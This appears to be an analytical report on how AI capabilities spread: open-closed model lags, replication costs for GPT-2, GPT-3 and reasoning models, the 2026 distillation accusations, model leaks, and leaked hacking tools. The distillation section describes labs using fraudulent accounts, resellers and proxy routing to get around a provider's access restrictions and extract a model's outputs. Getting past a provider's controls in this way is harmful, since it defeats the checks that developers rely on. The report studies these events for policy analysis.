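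The apparent trend also depends on the choice of benchmark. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

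The forum analysis finds that the lag has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 brought open models unusually close to the frontier. It finds the same pattern on public and private benchmarks, which share no questions, so tuning models to public tests probably doesn't explain it. But the analysis measures the trend from the smallest lag on record, so it would almost certainly show an increase.

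Both sides may be describing parts of a cycle. Cloutier and colleagues argue that a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method, and others then work it out and catch up. This would explain why Epoch AI found no gap in the summer of 2024 and a clear one after OpenAI introduced reasoning models that autumn. It would also fit the cyber results. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag came mostly from comparisons with models older than Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months after that model's jump. However, the two studies used different tests, which could explain the increase. AISI's comparison with 2025 is better evidence of a shorter lag in hacking, although it rests on two open models. For general ability, the lag has probably fallen since late 2024 on some popular indices, but the decline is not steady enough across benchmarks to project forwards safely.

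### What the lag depends on

Very few developers determine the lag between closed and open models. Of the 324 open models in yaroslavvb's data, only 23 were better than every open model before them. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the lag would have been almost twice as long.

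Those companies can change their minds about releasing weights. Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, who said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on those grounds. Meta, by contrast, decided to open Muse Spark. A company may publish weights so that developers everywhere build on its models, and stop when it would earn more by keeping the best ones to itself.

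Developers also need chips to train a competitive model. The United States has tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to such chips. It adds that DeepSeek is switching to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which could reduce the effect of the rules. Tom's Hardware forecasts that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind if chip controls and new defences against distillation both hold them back. New restrictions would take time to affect the lag, because much of the training for the models released in autumn 2026 probably took place before the rules tightened.

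## Attempts to rebuild a capability without the original weights

An average lag doesn't show how much work or money it took to catch up, but a few of the developers who did so have published enough detail to follow their work. GPT-2 is the oldest case, and people have rebuilt it so often that it has the longest cost record of any single AI model.

### GPT-2 from $50,000 to $48

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in four sizes from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI published only the smallest at first because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the second size in May and the third in August.

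By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later in August, a group at Brown University published the weights of a full-size replica, so the restriction had lasted six months. OpenAI published its own full-size model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

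Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students who had never worked on language models did most of the work on the Brown replica. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another university. For training data, they followed OpenAI's published method and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes. OpenAI had not explained in detail how it cleaned the pages, and the students asked its researchers several times but got no answers. Their model still predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test datasets.

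The students estimated that training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google donated. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, estimates that OpenAI's original training run cost slightly less, about $43,000, for 32 of Google's AI chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. The students therefore saved nothing on computing, but they didn't have to repeat the research that had shown the design was worth training.

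Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would not last, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, which let motivated people replicate it. OpenAI said it published the largest version to help people detect GPT-2's output and to complete its staged release as a test case. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

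The next well-documented full-size attempt came five years later, in July 2024, when Karpathy trained the model in 24 hours on a rented server with eight H100 chips. The server cost $28 an hour, or $672 in total, according to Morales's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) confirms that this was the largest version and mentions Karpathy's warning that his evaluations were not comprehensive. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) notes that Karpathy had also trained a GPT-2 for $20 that May, but it was the smallest version, with a twelfth of the parameters. The $20 figure therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the cost of full-size attempts.

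Karpathy's later project, nanochat, has a more precise target. A model has to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, the average of 22 tests. The project became known in October 2025 as a way to train a chatbot for $100, but that model scored only 0.2219, according to its GitHub description. Beating GPT-2 took about 12 hours and $300. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy needed three hours and about $73 (Willison, 2026). Another improvement in March reduced this to two hours and $48, according to a copy of the project's documentation on GitLink. Apidog also gives $48 for a later run of 1.65 hours, but at $24 an hour that run would have cost about $40.

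| Date | Builder | Evidence of a match | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI | Original model | $43,000 |
| Aug 2019 | Brown students | Same size, similar text prediction | $50,000 |
| Jul 2024 | Karpathy | Same size, limited tests | $672 |
| Oct 2025 | nanochat | Slightly higher CORE score | $300 |
| Jan 2026 | nanochat | CORE score of 0.2585 | $73 |
| Mar 2026 | nanochat | CORE score of 0.2571 | $48 |

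The cost fell about 900-fold in the seven years between OpenAI's original and the March 2026 run, or 2.6-fold a year. Karpathy calculated almost the same annual rate, 2.5-fold, from the January run. At 2.6-fold a year, someone with a tenth of the necessary budget would wait about 2.4 years for the cost to fall to what they have.

These targets are close but not identical. The nanochat models differ from GPT-2 in design and training data. The March run beat the target score by only 0.0006, and the project's documentation warns that CORE scores can be noisy. The March improvement came from switching to a dataset that Nvidia had prepared, and the $48 doesn't include the cost of preparing it.

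The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell about 2.2-fold a year until July 2024 and 5-fold a year after that. The later runs all used the same kind of server at a similar hourly price, so nearly all of the faster decline came from better software and data. Progress may not have sped up, though, because few people were trying to set cost records for GPT-2 in the early 2020s, and a $672 run may have been possible well before Karpathy tried it.

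A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a cleaner measure of the gains from better methods. Contestants train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text, always on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, uses the contest to compare the progress of human researchers and AI agents. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to 4o4 AI, a 31-fold improvement in 22 months, or 6.6-fold a year. But the contestants tuned their code for one tiny model on one type of server, so much of the gain may not carry over to large models.

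None of these figures include the cost of people's time. In a forum discussion of one of Karpathy's 2024 runs, a commenter guessed that OpenAI had spent at least ten times as much on the people who developed GPT-2 as on training it. The commenter added that Karpathy had reproduced the model but not the experiments behind it. The user who started the discussion, furrypony2718, replied that such runs show a technology's eventual cost rather than its development cost. The eventual cost is the relevant one for an outsider who wants an old capability.

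### GPT-3 and the nine case studies

Copying GPT-3 took much longer. The model was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and let people use it only through its own service. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like" by his definition, meaning that they predicted text, used all their weights for every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. The other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons.

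DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 but did not release it. Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself. It was also the first model of similar quality whose weights outsiders could get, although researchers needed Meta's approval to download them. BLOOM, from an international research project, soon became available to anyone. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90 percent confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

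Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, by a research collective called EleutherAI. A cloud company gave EleutherAI free computing power, but the collective's model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

| Cottier's estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
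| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The total computing cost fell about eightfold in two years, or 2.9-fold a year, close to the long-run rate for GPT-2. The estimates are rough, with a 90 percent range of $15 million to $130 million for GPT-3's total. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI used.

In both columns, the total is about four times the cost of the final run. A developer that reports only the cost of its final run therefore leaves out most of the computing it used and all the salaries.

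Cottier concluded that access to computing was the biggest obstacle for developers of GPT-3-like models, followed by finding people with the right machine-learning and engineering experience. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, because raw data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas became public. He estimated that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries for the average project. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped developers up most, followed by sponsored computing and then free software for training large models. These rankings are one researcher's judgement from a small sample, and he expected some of the patterns to change for later models.

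Running such a model was far cheaper than developing it. Cottier estimated that computing for the largest deployment he considered viable would cost 20 percent as much as development, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 68 percent. Smaller uses cost much less. Someone running BLOOM independently could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240. Producing text equal to 1 percent of Twitter's volume for a year would cost $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for salaries. He concluded that a government trying to limit the spread of a model has more leverage over its development than over its use. His estimates predate reasoning models, which use far more computing for each answer, so the 20 percent figure may be too low for them.

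### Reasoning models and the price of the last step

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored about as well as the full version of o1 on a hard mathematics competition. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how to train a reasoning model.

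DeepSeek began with V3, a general model it had finished the previous month. V3 wrote a group of answers to each practice question, and a program checked which were correct when the question had a definite answer. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like the better-than-average ones in each group. An experimental version trained with only this method improved its score on the mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

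DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which it priced at $294,000. Building a reasoning model from scratch costs much more because it includes training the base model. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek said that training the base model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.58 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The reasoning step therefore accounts for only 5 percent of the combined cost. DeepSeek also said that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. If those added as much as they did for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, V3's computing would have cost roughly $20 million, excluding salaries.

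The price of the last step fell further within weeks. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere presented s1, a version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 questions with worked solutions written by a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $40 at the Amazon rate quoted earlier.

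On the same mathematics competition, s1 scored 57 percent, ahead of o1-preview's 45 percent. But on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, s1 scored 60 percent, behind o1-preview's 73 percent. Training on a thousand worked solutions can teach a model to use its existing knowledge more carefully, but it adds very little new knowledge of physics or biology.

As with Alpaca, most of s1's ability came from a model that another company had already paid to train. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At a realistic speed for an H100, that is roughly 2.4 million chip-hours, about 350,000 times as many as the final step used. The $40 also excludes what Google spent training the model that wrote the solutions.

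In the terms used earlier, the cost of obtaining a model (A) has two parts:

A = cost of the base model + cost of the last step

If someone publishes a strong base model, outsiders pay almost nothing for it and can add a capability for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. If the only strong base models are closed, an outsider must first spend millions to train one. An open release can therefore make a later capability cheap to copy, even though the released model doesn't have that capability yet.

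The quality of the base model also limits what the last step can do. DeepSeek tried its reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 47 percent on the mathematics competition, compared with 71 percent for the much larger V3. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained on R1's answers scored 73 percent. Training on a stronger model's answers made up for a weaker base, at least in mathematics, but the method depends on someone having already built the stronger model.

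### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, the student model is trained to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training reduces

loss = −Σ p_teacher(x) × ln p_student(x)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens x. Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 60 percent, "big" 30 percent and "huge" 10 percent. The student then learns from a single example that all three words fit and how well each one does.

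Outsiders seldom get full probabilities from a closed model. They usually get only its text, so the student is trained only on the word "large" and has to learn the alternatives from many other examples. The loss for each token x in the text is −ln p_student(x), the same loss developers use to train a model on human writing.

Distillation can still be much cheaper than reinforcement learning. A model that learns by trial and error may need many attempts to solve a hard problem, and it learns little if it never succeeds. In distillation, the student model trains on a teacher model's solution, which shows every step. The developer can also discard wrong solutions before training, at least where a program can check them.

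Instead of writing solutions, the teacher can grade the student's answers, which gives the developer a reward for reinforcement learning on tasks with no simple test. OpenAI says Chinese developers now combine generated data with large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Distillation is routine and legal, and AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The disputes are about using a competitor's model without permission.

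### The accusations of 2026

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research. In the letter, OpenAI also described Chinese companies getting around access restrictions by sending requests through third parties and unauthorised resellers.

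Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's requests included having Claude grade answers and set out its reasoning step by step. MiniMax concentrated on coding and on running agents, and moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

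By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, on a larger scale than it had previously alleged. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one operation, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi and Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, which now calls itself Z.ai. It said some developers had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, or had bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. The same month, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

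DeepSeek's researchers answered the earlier accusation about R1 during the review of the *Nature* paper, denying that the model had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, couldn't rule out copying. But he thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed OpenAI's data, because other groups had since had success with DeepSeek's published method.

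This reply covers only R1, not the 2026 campaigns. Other suspicions, such as Graphistry's about GLM-5.2, are based on weaker evidence than Anthropic's account records.

The accusers also have an interest in the dispute. Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions on China, and evidence of copying strengthens its case. Computer Weekly points out that American AI companies also face accusations of using other people's data without permission. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute raises the question of where standard industry practice begins.

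Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. The counts are certainly large enough to matter in principle. Training s1 took 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 to train its small models on R1's answers. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times DeepSeek's 800,000, and even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are 150 times the number of examples used for s1. But some of the traffic may have been ordinary use mixed in to avoid detection, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rest went into training.

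The price would not have been much of an obstacle for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If an average answer were 2,000 tokens long and cost a hypothetical $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost $480,000 and 151 million would cost $4.5 million. Anthropic alleges that people used stolen credit cards, in which case they would have paid less.

Anthropic claims that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in "a fraction of the time" it would take to develop them independently. The disclosures don't quantify how much this shortens the lag between American and Chinese models or, as EconoTimes notes, distillation's role in China's AI industry. Estimating the saving in months would require training two versions of the same model, with and without the teacher model's answers, and measuring how long the version without them took to catch up. DeepSeek's experiment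 with the 32-billion-parameter models comes closest to this. Training on R1's answers produced a large gain in mathematics, but the student was far smaller than R1. A company already close to the frontier would probably gain less, because it has less to learn from a competitor's model.

MiniMax's quick switch suggests that distillation can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale. Because distillation requires access to the model being copied, it probably shortens the lag more for commercially available capabilities than for the most tightly restricted ones.

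### What makes rebuilding possible

The rebuilders all knew that somebody had already succeeded, and for a rich developer that knowledge can be all it lacks. DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computing to train a GPT-3-like model in 2020. According to Rethink Priorities, they seemed to lack the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making it larger would improve it so predictably. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI and others had not published the relevant papers, it would have taken another 6 months (90 percent range, 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the research behind it.

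A developer can delay competitors by keeping a new capability secret, because an announcement tells them what to aim for. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. A company that announces a dangerous capability to warn defenders gives up some of this delay.

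Published methods help people rebuild a restricted model even when they don't describe that model. The Brown students relied on Grover's code, and Meta built much of its GPT-3 replica on Megatron-LM, free training software from Nvidia. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Datasets, smaller models, software and technical details get published separately, and together they make it much easier to rebuild a model whose developer published none of them. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, and Nvidia's researchers had to spend time working out an equivalent, but once they published theirs, nobody else had to repeat that work.

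Very little of this information was public for o1. OpenAI had not published its training method, but DeepSeek still produced a comparable model within months. DeepSeek had its own strong base model, experienced researchers and enough chips, so a demonstration and a general description were apparently sufficient. The s1 team had much less computing power but could download the base model and a growing literature on the method. The Brown students had no such base model and trained from scratch, which they could afford only because GPT-2 was small.

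Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that in 2022 a developer with a total computing budget of about $2 million could replicate GPT-3 only if it had the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI companies. A developer with about $10 million could afford more failed runs and less efficient code, so four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough. Sponsors can cover part of the cost. Google donated the computing for the Brown replica, and French research agencies provided €3 million for BLOOM.

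Above a certain size, however, a model is hard to train without extra skill. A commenter in the forum discussion about GPT-2 pointed out that a model small enough to train on one server is far easier to train than one that needs thousands of chips. In a large cluster, chips fail regularly, and a faulty one can corrupt the results without any warning. None of the two-person projects had to deal with this. Their low costs are good evidence that rebuilding an old capability or adding to an open model is cheap, but they are a poor guide to what it takes to match a new frontier model from scratch.

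## Case histories of leaked models and leaked attack software

The best-documented leak of an AI model is that of LLaMA, the Meta language model from which the Stanford researchers built Alpaca.

### LLaMA, week by week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications for access from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories. Meta said it would decide each application separately, and the licence prohibited commercial use. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters.

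On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so no single website has to host it. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

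Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, has described how the files spread that weekend. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, but he found Meta's private download link to the leaker among the first pieces to arrive. The leaker had included it by mistake. Presser used the link to download the models directly from Meta, then told everyone about it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and he assumes thousands of people got them there. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta also filed takedown requests against copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

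Presser believed the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person from the link. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin with The Verge but acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

At first, many people who had the files could do little with them. LLaMA continued a text but had not been trained to answer questions, and early users complained that it wrote nonsense. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which did not stop the model from repeating itself. After he changed them, he found the output close to GPT-3's. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

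On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, eased the hardware problem by publishing llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on a laptop. It used 4-bit quantisation to shrink the 7-billion-parameter version to 4 gigabytes. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running that version on his own laptop the same night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning.

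By 13 March, other users had run the smallest version on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. These were demonstrations more than useful tools. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token, so a 200-token answer would have taken about 33 minutes.

Alpaca came out the same day. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) report in *Alpaca* that they paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 worked examples and spent less than $100 on training, which took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. In a blind comparison with the OpenAI model that had written the examples, five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. But the test was small, and the researchers warned that Alpaca often made things up.

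On 30 March, researchers from several universities released Vicuna, which they had trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter version at around $300. The researchers had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. They called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics.

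Presser predicted on 6 March that people would have something like ChatGPT on their own computers within two years. Vicuna came close to ChatGPT just over three weeks later, at least in everyday conversation.

As with s1, the stated costs leave out training the base model. LMSYS lists 135,000 chip-hours for training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. At $2 an hour, Presser's figure for renting an A100, that training would cost $270,000, or 900 times what LMSYS spent on Vicuna.

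### How much of this the leak caused

Alpaca and Vicuna, both built on LLaMA that March, would probably have been made without the leak. Meta was already giving the weights to researchers, and it had received more than 100,000 requests for access by July (Meta, 2023). Both teams worked at the kind of institution that Meta had invited to apply. The Stanford group also asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights, which suggests it was trying to respect the licence.

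Some of the uses that alarmed people did not depend on the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that other users prompted to write hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

After the leak, anyone could get LLaMA without Meta's approval, including hobbyists with no institution behind them. The leak also made legitimate projects more useful to people outside Meta's access programme. For example, LMSYS at first published Vicuna only as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, which worked only for people who already had those weights.

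The access programme also made a leak likely. If each approved person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting the files, the formula used for repeated attacks gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 recipients would do so, and over 99 percent with 5,000 recipients. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta that, given the minimal protections, it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

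Meta could have let researchers use LLaMA on Meta's computers, so that they had no files to post. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers consider this kind of structured access for models that may be too risky to publish. Structured access would have limited what researchers could do. For example, Gerganov could not have written llama.cpp without the files.

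Legal alternatives came out soon after the leak. Seger and colleagues list eight organisations that had recently released large models openly. One was the American company MosaicML, which published a 7-billion-parameter model on 5 May 2023 and said the model matched LLaMA's smallest version. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the following week, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

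The leak therefore gave the public LLaMA's smallest version about two months early and its largest about four and a half months early. These estimates assume that the leak didn't affect Meta's plans, which is uncertain. Meta said within days of the leak that it would not give up its open research practices (Fortune, 2023), so it may already have intended to release an open successor. But Meta also saw outside developers improve LLaMA for free, which could have encouraged it to release Llama 2 sooner. If so, the leak sped up public access by more than these estimates.

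The leak made less difference when measured from GPT-3. It came 33 months after OpenAI described GPT-3 and gave anyone who wanted it a model that did better on most benchmarks. Without the leak, they would have waited at most 38 months, until Llama 2 came out.

In the months between the leak and Llama 2, the licence may have favoured people with bad intentions, who had no reason to keep to it as careful researchers did. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, said that LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Biderman feared that the leak would also make companies less willing to share models with academics, but Meta, at least, responded by sharing its next model more widely.

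### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

A competitor can make a restriction ineffective without any leak. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI admitted users gradually from a waiting list, and they could use the model only through OpenAI's service, which blocked some requests.

On 22 August, 138 days after that announcement, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model with a similar purpose. People needed no invitation or subscription, as Nieman Lab notes, and could train the model further on any images they liked. It also ran on a gaming graphics card. Its developers had trained their own model with a more efficient design rather than copying DALL-E 2's weights. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the computing for the training cost about $600,000.

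OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. It credited better safety systems, but competition was probably also a reason, because a waiting list does little to restrict a capability that people can get elsewhere.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users reportedly had Stable Diffusion before its release and used it to make fake pornographic images of celebrities. The database dates the incident to 17 August, so the leak made the model public only five days early. If Stability AI had planned to keep the model closed, the same leak could have mattered for months.

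### NovelAI and Miqu

Stable Diffusion's release led to another leak within seven weeks. NovelAI, an American subscription service for writing stories, had trained Stable Diffusion further to draw in an anime style. On 6 October 2022, days after NovelAI began selling the image service, hackers broke into its code repositories. The company's software and image models soon appeared on 4chan.

Anyone with a suitable gaming graphics card could then make the same kind of images without a subscription. The leaked model worked with software that hobbyists already used for Stable Diffusion, so they had little new to learn. They also blended it with other models to make new ones. The leak saved them much less than the LLaMA leak did, though, because the base model, which was expensive to train, was already free.

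Of the leaked models, NovelAI's stayed useful the longest. In July 2023, Stability AI released a larger base model, Stable Diffusion XL, which hobbyists could use to build better animation models without the stolen file. NovelAI later published the leaked generation's weights for research and personal use. It described the model as its "oldest anime model" on the download page, NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*, which apparently dates from August 2024. By then the company was selling much better models, and the stolen copy had not changed in almost two years.

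Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. About three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

The leaked copy was quantised, so it was probably a little less accurate than Mistral's original. It still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in early community tests, according to The Decoder, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. At 4 bits per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes, so someone with two good gaming graphics cards could run it at home.

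Mensch seemed unconcerned. He didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files but commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral had made the model by training Llama 2 further, had finished the main stage of training about four months before the leak, and already had newer models. In April 2024, Meta published Llama 3, which included a stronger model of the same size under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. After that, few people had a reason to use Miqu.

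| Leaked model | How it got out | Date of leak | Legal alternative | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Reported early leak | 17 Aug 2022 | Official release, 22 Aug 2022 | 5 days |
| NovelAI | Break-in | 6 Oct 2022 | Stable Diffusion XL, Jul 2023 | Over 9 months |
| LLaMA | Probably an approved applicant | 3 Mar 2023 | Llama 2, 18 Jul 2023 | 4.5 months |
| Miqu | Customer's employee | 28 Jan 2024 | Llama 3, 18 Apr 2024 | Under 3 months |

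Miqu was built from Llama 2 and NovelAI's model from Stable Diffusion. Anyone could already download both base models, so the leaks exposed only what each company had added. These leaks provide little evidence about how a capability found only in one company's base model would spread after a leak.

### Leaked attack software

The leaked models had mostly harmless uses. In older cases of leaked attack software, the leaked file was itself a weapon, and criminals and states used some of these files within weeks.

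On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, on 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files so that attackers can demand a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and Britain's National Health Service had to cancel thousands of appointments. The NotPetya attack on 27 June also used EternalBlue and caused even greater financial losses.

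The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Both countries already had skilled hackers, but the leak gave them a tool they could use immediately. Leaks can therefore help well-funded attackers as well as amateurs.

Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw on 14 March, a month before the leak and 59 days before WannaCry. The attack succeeded because many organisations had not installed the patch. They had an adaptation buffer but did not use it, which is the problem a reader raised about Toner's proposals.

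Mirai was a program that took over poorly protected devices, such as internet-connected cameras, and used them to flood websites with traffic. It spread because one of its authors posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, on 21 October, attackers used a variant against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and cut off many Americans from Twitter, Netflix and other services. At the end of November, an attack with another variant disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

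Security researchers have since named dozens of Mirai variants. An exact count would mean little, because it depends on how much of the code has to change to make a new variant. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but other people kept using the code.

Babuk, a ransomware program like WannaCry, took longer to spread widely. In September 2021, someone who claimed to belong to the gang behind it posted its full source code on a Russian-language forum. In May 2023, the security company SentinelOne reported that ten ransomware families used Babuk's code to attack one common type of business server. They began to appear in the second half of 2022, about a year after the leak. The count covers only that type of server, so the total was probably higher.

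The Babuk leak also helped some victims, because it included decryption keys that the security company Avast used to build a free recovery tool in October 2021. Defenders who study leaked attack software quickly can sometimes learn as much from it as attackers do.

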